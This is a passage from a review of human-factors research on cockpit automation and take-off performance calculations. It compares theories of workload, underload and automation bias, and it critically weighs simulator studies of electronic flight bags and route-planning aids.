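Some early experiments suggest that automation helps most when people are busy. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites work in which people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a more complicated cockpit simulator task. These results give the relief theory some support, although an autopilot takes over steering rather than calculation.

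A researcher could test the theory on calculation by having crews prepare the same departure once with tables and once with a tablet, while handling a second task each time. If crews do no better on the second task when they use the tablet, it has not freed any attention they can use.

### Work that moves to the busy minutes

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. She argues that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of jobs. Removing the easy parts of the work can make the difficult parts harder. On a flight deck, this means automating the arithmetic, which was easy to specify, and leaving the crew to notice when somebody has used the wrong weight.

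Checking a computer's answer is also work. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which performance got worse with computer help, because people still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Often they can't check it properly, because the calculation may involve more factors than a person can follow, so they can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. A pilot can't retrace an optimised thrust calculation during taxi, but can judge whether a speed of 129 knots looks right.

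Earl Wiener, who studied airline automation at the University of Miami, used the term "clumsy automation" for equipment that saves pilots effort when they have time and adds effort when they don't. Slides from GSAW (2012), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, quote his complaint that such automation "creates bottlenecks where pilots are least able to deal with them".

Setting up a flight computer takes about as long for a short flight as for a long one. Wiener, Chute and Moses report in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999) that the FAA stopped Mesa Airlines from flying between Fort Worth and Houston because of the workload that automation caused on such a short leg. A DC-9 pilot wrote to a trade magazine that "programming" his older aircraft for that trip would take him no more than ten seconds.

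Late changes to take-off figures could work in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew using paper tables spends eight minutes on the calculations at the gate and two more when the runway changes during taxi, because the new chart is only a few pages away. With a tablet, they spend four minutes at the gate but three on the change, since they have to re-enter the data, recalculate, copy the results into the FMS and compare them. The total falls from ten minutes to seven, but the work during taxi rises from two minutes to three. A well-designed tablet might well make the late change quicker too.

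A researcher could test this by giving crews the same late change under both methods and recording workload minute by minute, since an average would hide the peak. If the peak is no higher with the tablet, the displacement theory is wrong about that tablet. People also adapt, which can hide the problem. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance* describes heart-surgery teams who adjusted both a new computer system and their own tasks to make the two fit. A flight crew might adjust its own tasks by dropping a comparison.

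Automation may displace errors as well as effort. Wiener and others suspected that digital systems would remove many small errors but introduce a few very large ones. This is plausible for take-off figures, because someone who misreads a table often reads a neighbouring row and makes a small error, whereas a wrong key can change the entered weight by 100 tonnes. It remains a hypothesis, and a simulator comparison that Wiener and colleagues describe found crew errors no more severe in an automated airliner than in an older related model.

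### Too little to do

Mark Young and Neville Stanton, who studied drivers of partly automated cars, proposed that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little and does not recover immediately when demand rises again.

As an illustration, a pilot might have 10 units of attention, of which watching the instruments takes 2 and a sudden runway change takes another 7. If the supply is fixed, the pilot copes with one unit to spare. If a quiet hour has reduced the supply to 6, the same change is too much, even though the pilot is trying just as hard. This loss of capacity distinguishes the theory's prediction from ordinary boredom, in which people have the capacity but don't use it.

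The evidence is suggestive at best. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when a computer found the target and they controlled the weapon release than under full automation. In slides in NASA's *Technology Transfer*, Hart shows that the average performance of 11 people got worse on a deliberately undemanding task. Shrinking attention would explain both results, but so would boredom or losing track of what the machine was doing. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on cars as mixed: some studies found a poor level of workload with partial automation, and others found about the same level as in manual driving.

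Hart also gives a reason to expect the opposite. She argues that people manage their time and effort rather than passively turning demands into performance, so a pilot with little to do may work ahead. A crew that uses a quiet cruise to prepare for two possible runways will find a runway change easier.

A fair test would give pilots the same sudden recalculation after a quiet spell and after a moderately busy one, with equal information and equal rest. If they perform equally well in both cases, the theory is wrong. Even if the theory is right, it probably explains little about the last ten minutes before take-off, which are seldom quiet. It is more relevant when pilots calculate landing figures after hours of cruise.

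### Complacency and automation bias

Relief and displacement concern the amount of work, while theories of dependence concern how people use an answer that is nearly always right. Complacency means checking an automatic system too little, given its reliability and the consequences of an error, usually because it has worked well for a long time. Automation bias means following an automatic cue despite contradictory information, or failing to act because no cue appeared, even though other available information showed that action was needed.

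In the invented flight, where the correct VR is 150 knots, a crew could show either form of the bias. If the tablet gives 129 and the FMS gives 150, a crew that uses the tablet's figure without asking why the two differ makes an error of commission. A crew makes an error of omission if it takes no action because no warning appears, even though the loadsheet in front of them gives a different weight. Complacency can lead to either error, because a pilot who never looks at the second source can't see the conflict. But a pilot can also look at both numbers and still trust the wrong one.

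Complacency is hard to prove from a single missed error, because someone who checks a reliable machine at sensible intervals will occasionally miss an error between checks. A researcher needs to know how much the crew checked and how much checking would have been reasonable.

How strongly people depend on automation may also vary with what it does for them. *What to Automate* (2013) summarises a distinction that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens drew in 2000 between the type of automation, meaning which part of a person's thinking it supports, and its level, meaning how much control it has. Their scheme has four stages, and a take-off calculation can pass through all of them:

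- **Acquiring information:** a datalink brings the weights and the weather to the aircraft.
- **Analysing it:** a program works out the speeds for a given weight, runway and flap setting.
- **Choosing an action:** the program recommends a flap and thrust setting.
- **Carrying it out:** the system puts the values into the FMS.

Each stage can have a low or high level of automation. A program that lists three thrust options leaves the pilot more to decide than one that shows only its own choice. When a ground office sends finished figures straight into the FMS, nearly everything is automated except the decision to accept them.

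### Gains in routine, losses in failure

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation, in aviation and other fields. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated that order with the order of the results. A correlation of +1 means that the two orders match, −1 that they are reversed, and 0 that they are unrelated.

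| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and what state it is in) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine performance but worse recovery when the automation failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Automation did not consistently reduce workload, which fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. The average effect just missed statistical significance.

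The losses were largest when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This correlation is strong, but it comes from very few experiments, not all of which measured breakdowns. The result suggests that a program that chooses the thrust setting carries more risk than one that calculates the speeds for a setting the pilots have chosen.

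All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and critics doubt that the results apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and neither their workload nor their performance during failures changed as the lumberjack model predicts. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers can't deduce how people will perform in one from experiments on the other.

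Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck, but the computer that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, and such an aid might well help people deal with a stuck valve. They also noted that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. Its awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings did fit the model.

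The objection about the valve is good, but it removes a counterexample without showing that the effect occurs in professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that this question remains open. Johnson (2025) still calls the trade-offs clear, which is too strong.

Neither side's experiments closely match the case of a wrong take-off weight. In the breakdown trials that Onnasch and colleagues combined, the automation stopped and people had to take over, whereas a performance calculator with a wrong weight in it keeps working and nobody takes over. The situation awareness results come closer because they include some cases in which people followed wrong advice, but they were mixed. A direct test presents a wrong figure alongside information that contradicts it, as later experiments on reliance do. If crews catch the error as often in automatic figures as in figures they worked out themselves,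 the dependence theory is wrong.

### Speeds that the cockpit stores

The theories so far place the problem in one pilot's mind. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Edwin Hutchins looks instead at the whole flight deck, including its instruments and papers. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and qualified pilot, had watched crews on more than 100 airline flights. His example is the landing speeds of the MD-80, an airliner with a mix of old and new equipment.

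About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the crew still has time, the pilot monitoring reads the aircraft's weight from the fuel display. A booklet has one card for roughly every 2,000 lb, and the pilot turns to the card for that weight and props it up where both pilots can see it. For example, the card for 122,000 lb gives 227 knots as the lowest manoeuvring speed with flaps and slats in, and 128 knots as the landing speed with full flap. The pilot monitoring reads the speeds aloud. Both pilots then slide small plastic markers, called bugs, around the edge of their airspeed dials to those speeds.

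From then on, the pilots can check whether the needle lines up with a bug instead of remembering and subtracting numbers such as 227 and 128. As the aircraft slows, the pilot flying watches the needle approach a bug and calls for the next flap setting. On the final approach, an orange bug marks the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so the speed is within five knots of the target if the needle points to any part of it.

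Hutchins concludes that the speed bugs make much of the pilots' memory work unnecessary rather than improving their memory, because the cockpit as a whole now stores the speeds. A bug stays in place when the controller interrupts, and the crew can do the work early and use the result later. Speaking the speeds aloud also lets the pilot flying hear them while their eyes are busy, an arrangement that multiple resource theory supports.

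The procedure works just as smoothly with a wrong number. If the pilot picks the wrong card, the speeds read aloud, the bugs on both dials and the final cross-check can all match. A gross error check needs a separate reference, and if every copy of the figure in the cockpit comes from the same mistake, the pilot can compare it only with their own sense of what is normal. The routine does not require the pilot to develop that sense. Bainbridge had argued that people keep knowledge available by using it often, and she observed that they can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

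*Use of Erroneous Parameters at Takeoff* (2008), a study by the Applied Anthropology Laboratory in Paris for France's accident investigators and civil aviation authority, applied Hutchins's analysis to take-off. A pilot who copies a speed into the FMS holds it in mind for a few seconds and doesn't need to compare it with speeds from earlier flights, which may explain why gross errors go unnoticed. By contrast, crews handle so many weights that they may have no room left in memory to compare any of them with a typical value.

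This inference goes further than Hutchins did. He thought that pilots also compare the speeds with values they remember for an aircraft of that weight, and that repeated use of the cards might teach them the pattern. He described a procedure and did not measure what anyone remembered. The MD-80 card also shows the weight next to the speeds, a few inches below the display of the aircraft's actual weight, so a crew can notice a wrong card at any time until landing. A screen may lack this safeguard. If the crew puts a tablet back in its holder and only the speeds remain in view, they can no longer compare the two weights.

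A researcher could test the prediction by giving pilots a weight and flap setting and asking them to estimate the speed without documents. The results would count against the theory if pilots who had only used screens did as well as those who had used tables, and if both groups rejected 129 knots for a 230-tonne aircraft. Surveys and observation are needed to find out whether working pilots have lost this sense of magnitude.

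### Predictions for four situations

The theories can all be true, because a tablet may reduce crews' work at the gate, increase it during taxi and still leave them unable to spot a wrong figure. Their predictions differ most for late changes and wrong outputs. Most of the theories predict that automation will appear successful in normal flight.

| Theory | Preparation at the gate | Late change | Normal flight | Wrong output |
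|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | Less work, more attention for planning | Less work than with tables | Attention to spare | Crews catch more errors, because they have time to check |
| Displacement | Less work | More work than with tables, in less time | Less work | Crews miss errors that arrive at busy moments |
| Underload | Little effect while the crew is busy | Slow response after a long quiet spell | Attention shrinks | Crews miss errors after a quiet spell |
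| Dependence | Fewer checks as trust grows | Crews accept new figures readily | Good performance | Crews miss errors even when other information contradicts them |
| Cockpit memory | Crews match figures but remember few | New values replace old ones that nobody memorised | Good performance from markers and displays | Crews miss errors when every copy agrees |

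## Simulator experiments comparing manual and automated work

In a flight simulator, researchers can give every crew the same weather, runway and interruptions, and change only the equipment. Published simulator experiments that compare paper tables with a performance calculator are hard to find, for either V-speeds or weight and balance. Researchers have instead put charts and manuals on a screen, automated route planning, or compared an old cockpit with a new one. The simulator evidence on take-off figures is therefore indirect, and its value depends on how closely each task resembles reading, typing and checking a weight.

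### Charts and manuals on a screen

Seamster and Kanki (2007), in *Beyond Electronic Flight Bag (EFB) Approval*, compared paper documents with an EFB in full-motion simulators. They formed 20 crews from 40 volunteers who flew the same aircraft type for one airline, and randomly assigned each crew to paper or the EFB. The EFB was a 10.4-inch touch screen with charts, operating manuals, airport information and the list of equipment that an aircraft may fly without. Crews used it to find and read information. It had no take-off calculator, so nothing they typed into it could give them a wrong speed.

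The flight lasted three hours and included several route changes, a diversion, and a taxi to the gate in poor visibility. Instructors rated each pilot's performance and head-down time in six parts of the flight. The head-down scale ran from 0 to 100, with 50 representing an average crew in that phase. After the flight, each pilot completed a questionnaire adapted from NASA-TLX, giving six workload ratings for each part, for a total of 36.

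The two groups did not differ significantly on 26 of those 36 items. Nine of the other ten favoured the EFB, and seven of those nine came from the second half of the flight. Head-down ratings averaged 18.8 points lower with the EFB. The instructors also rated the EFB crews' performance about half a point higher on a six-point scale, with significant differences in verifying the FMS during the climb and in following procedures later on.

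The EFB pilots reported less physical demand, effort and stress, as might be expected when they no longer had to leaf through binders, but none of the ten significant items concerned mental demand. The result is therefore limited evidence about automated calculation, which is meant to reduce mental work as well as paper handling.

The EFB did worse on only one item, how rushed the pilots felt during preflight. Seamster and Kanki attributed this to unfamiliarity, because the crews had practised on desktop computers and were using the real device for the first time. They may well be right. In interviews reported by the Flight Safety Foundation (1992), 32 of 37 Boeing 767 pilots at the airline Britannia said that when they first changed over, their workload was often higher than in the older 737. But preflight always came first in the experiment, so the effect of a new device can't be separated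 from the effect of preflight itself, when crews have a lot to set up before a deadline. A second flight with the same crews would have helped to separate them. The result could also be due to chance, since 36 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold produce about two false positives on average.

The results in favour of the EFB have weaknesses too. The instructors could see which documents a crew was using, and one of the four tended to rate more leniently, although each instructor rated at least two crews of each kind. The EFB crews also had new colour charts, while the paper crews had their usual black and white ones, so some of the benefit may have come from the colour. The pilots rated their preflight workload about three hours after the event.

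### One pilot and a tablet

A tablet might help a pilot flying alone more than it helps a crew, because a lone pilot has nobody else to hold the chart. Two small experiments with student pilots and instructors tested this, with quite different results.

*Impact of Electronic Flight Bag (EFB) on Single Pilot Performance and Workload* (Suppiah, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 16 pilots flew a basic simulator of a light aircraft towards an airport three miles away in clear weather. Each pilot flew four approaches, two with paper charts and two with a tablet. On one of the two paper approaches and one of the two tablet approaches, the controller told the pilot at the last moment to climb away and land on a different runway.

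The change of runway raised the average NASA-TLX score from 29.1 to 47.4. Scores were similar with the tablet chart (38.9) and the paper chart (37.6). However, the published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 points lower with the tablet to about 10 points higher, so the study could have missed a real effect half as large as that of the runway change. Suppiah and colleagues suggest that a larger sample would have made the difference between charts significant, but it might equally have confirmed that the difference is close to zero.

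In *The Effect of Electronic Flight Bag Use on Pilot Performance*, Haddock and Beckman had 14 instrument-rated students fly in simulated cloud towards Memphis, which has several parallel runways and many similar approach charts. When the controller told them which approach to expect, the students had to find the chart, tune the radios and read out the minimums (the lowest height to which they could descend without seeing the runway) while flying by hand. Each student did this once with a printed book of charts and once with a tablet, and half used the tablet first.

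| Measure | Paper | Tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude within 100 feet | 53% of readings | 76% |
| Heading within 10 degrees | 54% of readings | 80% |
| Airspeed within 10 knots | 57% of readings | 73% |
| On course for the runway | 44% of readings | 83% |
| Correct minimums at the first attempt | 36% of pilots | 100% |

Nine of the 14 students got the minimums right only with the tablet, and none got them right only with paper. A result this one-sided would hardly ever happen by chance. The times for setting up the approach are unusable because the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, setup was about a minute and a half faster with the tablet, but according to the results table it took about that much longer, presumably because somebody swapped two numbers.

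The two experiments probably produced different results because their tasks differed. Suppiah and colleagues handed each pilot the right chart for a visual approach in good weather, so the pilot barely needed it. The students at Memphis had to search for the chart, which is much easier with a tablet, and four of them picked a wrong one from the book.

A performance calculator should bring a similar benefit, because a pilot who isn't looking through tables can't read from the wrong page or row. But the Memphis students only had to select an approach by name to see a chart that somebody else had prepared and checked, whereas a crew using a performance calculator has to enter the data itself. The experiment removed searching as a source of error without adding data entry as a new one, so the gain in accuracy is probably larger than a calculator would bring.

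### Planning a route round a storm

*Effects of Modes of Cockpit Automation on Pilot Performance and Workload* (Gil, Kaber and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on route planning, a task closer to arithmetic. It recruited 13 pilots and analysed the results of 12. The pilots flew a desktop simulation of a Boeing 767 towards Reno, Nevada, where a thunderstorm blocked the way. They had to find a route around it that left enough fuel at the start of the approach, and have it in the flight management system (FMS) before the aircraft reached a certain point. Each pilot flew three times at each of three levels of automation.

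| Level of automation | What the pilot did | Distance allowed, longer and shorter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Picked waypoints one by one, worked out the fuel by hand, typed the route into the FMS | 80 and 60 nautical miles |
| Middle | Chose among complete routes, checked the fuel figures on the screen, loaded the route | 27 and 20 nautical miles |
| Highest | Reviewed the computer's best route, confirmed it, pressed "execute" | 13 and 10 nautical miles |

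Pilots took longest with the lowest level of automation and least time with the highest. Their workload ratings, on a scale similar to the Bedford scale, differed significantly between all three levels and were highest when pilots did the most themselves. Heart rate also rose further above its resting value with the lowest level than with the highest. This difference appeared while pilots were choosing a route but not while they were entering it, so the thinking may have raised their heart rates more than the typing did. However, the thinking included choosing waypoints as well as calculating fuel.

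This is fairly good evidence for the relief theory, in which automation frees attention for other tasks. The same people used all three levels, and two different measures showed the same pattern. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of automating calculation, because the fuel sum, the choice of route and the typing were all removed together. Gil and colleagues also point out that in some experiments of this type, the more automated versions have simpler, better-designed screens, which would reduce workload by themselves.

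Under the shorter limit, however, pilots with the highest level of automation were the least likely to finish in time. Gil and colleagues had expected them to do best, and attribute the result to the time limits, which they had based on the judgement of an expert pilot with experience of the tool. The limits reduced the time available by more than the automation reduced the work. At an assumed speed of 480 knots, pilots at the lowest level had seven and a half minutes to work out a route, while those at the highest had 75 seconds to review one.

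Airlines could make the same mistake with take-off figures. If a tablet recalculates in two minutes what used to take five, ground staff may start sending the final weights three minutes later, leaving the crew as short of time as before. The crew may even be worse off, because faster calculation doesn't speed up slow steps such as rereading a loadsheet.

When the pilots had less time, only the success rate changed, and only at the highest level of automation. The ratings and heart rates did not change. Studies of late loadsheets therefore need to record whether the crew finished the job, as well as how hard it felt.

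An earlier experiment by Kaber and colleagues (2009) bears more directly on late changes. As Gil and colleagues summarise it, pilots who had been relying on the FMS before a controller gave them a different runway had lower workload than pilots with less automation, but were more likely to forget critical procedures and make errors in flight path control. The attention freed by the lower workload did not go into being ready for a change.

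### Old and new cockpits

Comparisons of whole aircraft are more realistic than comparisons of tools, but harder to interpret. In *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication*, Kanki, Gregorich and colleagues (1991) had volunteer airline crews fly a simulated mission in either the DC-9-30, which had traditional instruments, or the MD-88, a later derivative with electronic displays and much more automation. Wiener, the critic of "clumsy automation", was among the researchers.

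The DC-9 crews rated their workload lower than the MD-88 crews did. Differences in performance were mostly small, and all favoured the DC-9 crews. If automation simply relieved pilots of work, the MD-88 crews should have reported the lower workload.

The workload ratings are hard to compare because they came from different people in the two aircraft. The two cockpits also differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference raised the workload. Mission length probably matters too, as it did for Mesa Airlines. The experiment is good evidence that a more automated cockpit does not always mean less work, but it provides little evidence about performance calculators.

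One reason automation may fail to reduce workload is that it takes over the wrong part of the job. Berg and Sheridan give an example in *The Impact of Physical and Mental Tasks on Pilot Mental Workload*. Seven pilots rated an autopilot flight with many instructions to carry out later, such as descending at five minutes and slowing down at eight, about as demanding as a hand-flown flight with hardly anything to remember. One pilot crashed towards the end of the autopilot flight while still reporting low stress, though that pilot's workload and difficulty ratings had risen sharply.

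Unlike an autopilot, a performance calculator takes over mental work, but the crew still have to remember that the temperature has changed, that the loadsheet is provisional, or that they haven't yet compared the speeds. Berg and Sheridan's result suggests that a few such unfinished tasks can take up a pilot's full mental capacity even when the autopilot is flying.

*Single-Pilot Workload Management in Entry-Level Jets* (Burian, Pruchnicki and colleagues, 2013), an FAA report, examined where single pilots have trouble with modern automation. Fourteen pilots flew two legs in a simulator of the Cessna Citation Mustang, a small jet that one person may fly. Eight owned their aircraft and six flew for a living. The researchers analysed four busy periods, including reprogramming a route, descending quickly to make way for an aircraft in an emergency, and relaying messages for a lost pilot while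 preparing an approach.

The pilots completed about two thirds of the main tasks without difficulty. Most of those who had difficulty had made a mistake using the avionics, the integrated electronic system for navigation and display. Owners did as well as professionals, and flying experience made a significant difference in only one of the four periods. There was no manual version of the flight, so the results can't show whether the automation raised or lowered workload. The common programming errors fit the idea that automation replaces some errors with others.

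Pilots who ran into problems also tended to rate their own performance much lower, so they generally knew that something had gone wrong. Pilots can easily tell when an aircraft misses a required height, but they typically get no sign of a wrong take-off weight until the aircraft is on the runway.

### Faster work, unchanged ratings

In *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures*, NASA researchers Etherington, Kramer and colleagues tested whether better displays and shorter checklists help crews deal with failures. Twelve crews from three airlines flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator. In one flight, a hydraulic system lost all its fluid through a leak. In another, a blocked sensor caused a false airspeed reading on the captain's side. Each crew handled one failure using standard displays and the other using diagrams of the affected systems. Both setups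 included electronic checklists, but the ones used with the diagrams were shorter.

This experiment did automate a performance figure. With the standard version, crews had to look up the landing distance in tables and interpolate between the printed values. The new display showed the distance for the runway's condition. It also showed the nose angle and thrust to hold when the airspeed is unreliable, which otherwise come from a table.

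| Failure | Median time for the checklist, standard | With diagrams and shorter checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic leak | 8.0 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| False airspeed | 6.6 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Both reductions were statistically significant. One of the six crews that handled the leak with the standard version never checked the landing distance table, while the six crews with the new version made no errors. But the experimenters always gave crews the new version last, after a complete practice flight with it, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The shorter checklists also had less text as well as fewer tables, so it is unclear how much of the time saved came from the look-ups.

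The crews' NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly between the two versions for either pilot or either failure. But after the tests, one pilot said that the diagrams and checklists together "decrease the pilot workload quite significantly", and another comment mentioned lower workload. Pilots gave the new version a median usability score of 90 out of 100, compared with 80 for the standard one.

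The pilots may have meant something different by workload in their comments than in their ratings. For example, a pilot might rate the work at 48 out of 100 in both versions but spend 8 minutes on it in one and 4.7 in the other. Multiplying the rating by the time gives 384 and 226, so total effort falls by 41 per cent while the rating stays the same. NASA-TLX has no scale for duration, and a pilot may well judge the intensity of the work and ignore its length. If so, the comments and the ratings are both right. Alternatively, the pilots may have assumed that the new displays made the job easier because they liked them.

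The study of students at Memphis is a clearer example of preference being used in place of measured workload. After both flights, Haddock and Beckman asked how the student's "workload/stress level" had changed with the type of chart, rather than using a workload scale. Twelve of the 14 students answered that the tablet was much easier, and the other two found it somewhat easier. Their better flying with the tablet suggests that these answers had some basis. But people who have struggled with a book and enjoyed a tablet will give much the same answer whether the tablet saved them mental effort, time or annoyance. In the experiment with airline crews, annoyance and physical effort fell without a significant change in mental demand.

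Pilots' enthusiasm for a new device is good evidence that they will use it, but airlines have to measure separately whether it leaves crews more attention for checking.

### Which phases gain

The most consistent gains came in flight, when pilots had to find information or work out a new plan and had enough time. Airline crews with an EFB spent less time head-down during route changes and the diversion, students found the right approach, and the pilots heading for Reno planned faster and with less effort. Taxiing to the gate also improved, but that result doesn't apply to taxiing out for departure. The crews with the EFB were reading an airport map on the way in, whereas a crew with a late loadsheet has to type and compare numbers.

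Crews do most of their performance calculations during preflight, where the results are less favourable. Only Seamster and Kanki measured this phase separately, and the crews with the EFB felt more rushed. This may be only because the device was new to them. The finding is therefore a reason for airlines to let pilots practise thoroughly before relying on a tablet at the gate, but weak evidence that pilots who use one every day would have a higher workload.

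Automation had mixed effects when plans changed suddenly. At Memphis the tablet helped pilots with a newly assigned approach, but in the light aircraft it made no measurable difference when the runway changed. Pilots who had been relying on the FMS coped worse with a new runway, and those with the most automated planning tool ran out of time. The tablet worked well at Memphis because one search produced everything the pilot needed. A late change to take-off figures takes more steps, and in many cockpits the crew have to copy the result from one device to another. None of these experiments included a final loadsheet that arrived during taxi, which would be the most important test of the prediction that automation moves work into the busiest minutes.

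### How far to trust small groups of volunteers

Volunteers may differ from other pilots in ways that affect the results. Burian and colleagues wrote to 321 pilots for the Mustang experiment. Of these, 101 replied and 46 completed the questionnaires, and the researchers chose 14. Pilots who disliked the avionics or doubted their own skill with them had reason not to reply. Berg and Sheridan started with about 30 volunteers and ended with seven, because most of the others did not know high-performance aircraft well enough or could not spare the time. Both groups were probably more able or more motivated than the average pilot, so ordinary pilots might have more trouble with the same tasks.

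The Memphis sample has a different limitation. All 14 members of one class took part, which avoids self-selection, but all were young men who had grown up with touch screens. An airline captain who has used paper charts for 20 years might be quicker with the book.

Small samples can reveal large effects, especially when each pilot uses both tools and serves as their own comparison. The 18-point jump after a runway change and the correct minimums at Memphis are convincing for that reason. Small samples are much less useful for showing that two tools are equally good. Etherington and colleagues found no errors among the six crews who handled the hydraulic leak with the new display, but that result is consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with an error rate as high as 39 per cent.

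The problem is worse for take-off figures because errors are rare. If crews made an undetected error in one departure in 100 with tables and one in 200 with a tablet, a researcher would need about 4,700 simulated departures with each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No simulator programme could run that many, so researchers usually insert errors deliberately.

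## Experiments in which the automatic answer is wrong or missing

In some experiments, researchers make the computer give a wrong answer while the right information is available elsewhere. In others, the computer gives no answer, and pilots have to spot a problem or navigate by themselves. The second kind tests whether pilots keep the mental skills that automation has taken over.

### A poor route from the computer

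Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four flights on which thunderstorms lay across the planned route. Each pilot used one of three planning tools. With the simplest, pilots sketched a route on a map, waypoint by waypoint, and the computer worked out the fuel, times and altitudes. The second tool could also find the shortest route within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The third did all of this and also displayed its own proposed route as soon as the flight began.

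The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed so that the computer would propose a poor route. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, and its automatic proposal ran east between two severe storms that might merge, although a route further west was better.

| Flight | Computer's route | Sketching only | Proposal on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good, but close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
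| 2 | Best way round | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | Reasonable, slightly shorter | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The table shows how many pilots chose the computer's route or, on the second and fourth flights, went the same way round the storm. Layton and colleagues emphasise the four pilots in ten who accepted the poor proposal. But the groups were small, and a gap as wide as four against one would arise by chance about three times in ten. The first flight is stronger evidence, because a difference as large as the one found there would hardly ever arise by chance. The computer's route on that flight had nothing wrong with it, but six of the ten pilots who sketched their own chose to stay further from the storm.

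The computer's proposals also helped. On the second flight, four of the pilots who only sketched went south into a headwind, which added about eight minutes and used 3 per cent more fuel. Three of them had never looked at the wind map. On the third flight, one pilot's sketched detour around the whole storm used 24 per cent more fuel than the better western route.

### Why a proposal seen first changes the search

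The pilots who took the poor route did more than accept the computer's proposal. Nine of the ten with the automatic proposal worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five of those who only sketched routes. One pilot compared the proposal with the original route before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route, but dropped it when he saw moderate turbulence forecast along its last third. He accepted the remaining eastern route, though he said afterwards that he would prefer the western one.

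He rejected his own alternative, the western route, for a single fault and never went back to check whether the proposed eastern route had a worse one. People can accept a proposal that is already on the screen in this way without judging it to be good.

A ready-made route also changes where pilots look. On the first flight, pilots who were sketching had to choose the next leg at each waypoint. At one waypoint they had to zoom in, and the close-up map showed that the direct leg passed near the edge of the storm. Several wondered aloud whether the storm might move further than forecast. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at it on the national map, where it seemed clear of the storm, and showed no sign of considering that the forecast might be wrong. They had access to the same weather information, but they didn't have to look closely at that leg to complete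 their task.

For this reason, Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. They had built a trap into the third flight but did not foresee what would happen on the first, so they had overlooked much the same thing as the pilots.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) call it backward reasoning when a person starts from a finished recommendation and works back to the data. One remedy is to withhold the computer's answer until the person has made a first decision. According to their review of earlier experiments, this reduces overreliance, but users dislike it.

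The same remedy could apply to take-off speeds. A first officer who expects about 150 knots before pressing "calculate" will find 129 surprising, while one who sees 129 first may only check that it is a possible speed. The comparison with route planning is limited because choosing a route involves trade-offs between fuel, time and risk, whereas a correct set of inputs gives one VR. The remedy would also work only if the pilot can still estimate the speed.

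### Following the aid instead of the gauges

To find out whether an aid causes errors, researchers need a group that works without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task for just over an hour. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a waypoint, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

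There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

| Result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events when the aid was silent, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses when the aid was right, out of 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

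The aid therefore improved the average score but made its own failures much harder to catch. The average is a poor standard for an airline deciding whether to buy the aid for take-off calculations, because one unnoticed error of 60 tonnes can matter more than many small improvements on ordinary days.

The experiment gives little support to the theory that automation frees attention. Students with the aid followed the target no better than those without it, rated the work as equally difficult, and reported as much effort.

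The participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. Yet almost a quarter of them followed all six of its wrong instructions, and only one followed none. Telling pilots that a system can fail may therefore do little to make them check it.

Airline pilots have much more training and more reason to care. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with electronic displays in simulated flights where they could miss events or follow wrong cues. Trying to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

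Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, though Mosier and colleagues found this only in a later analysis of the data. Feeling responsible may make pilots check, or careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as responsible. Either way, an airline can't count on getting this benefit by telling crews it will hold them accountable.

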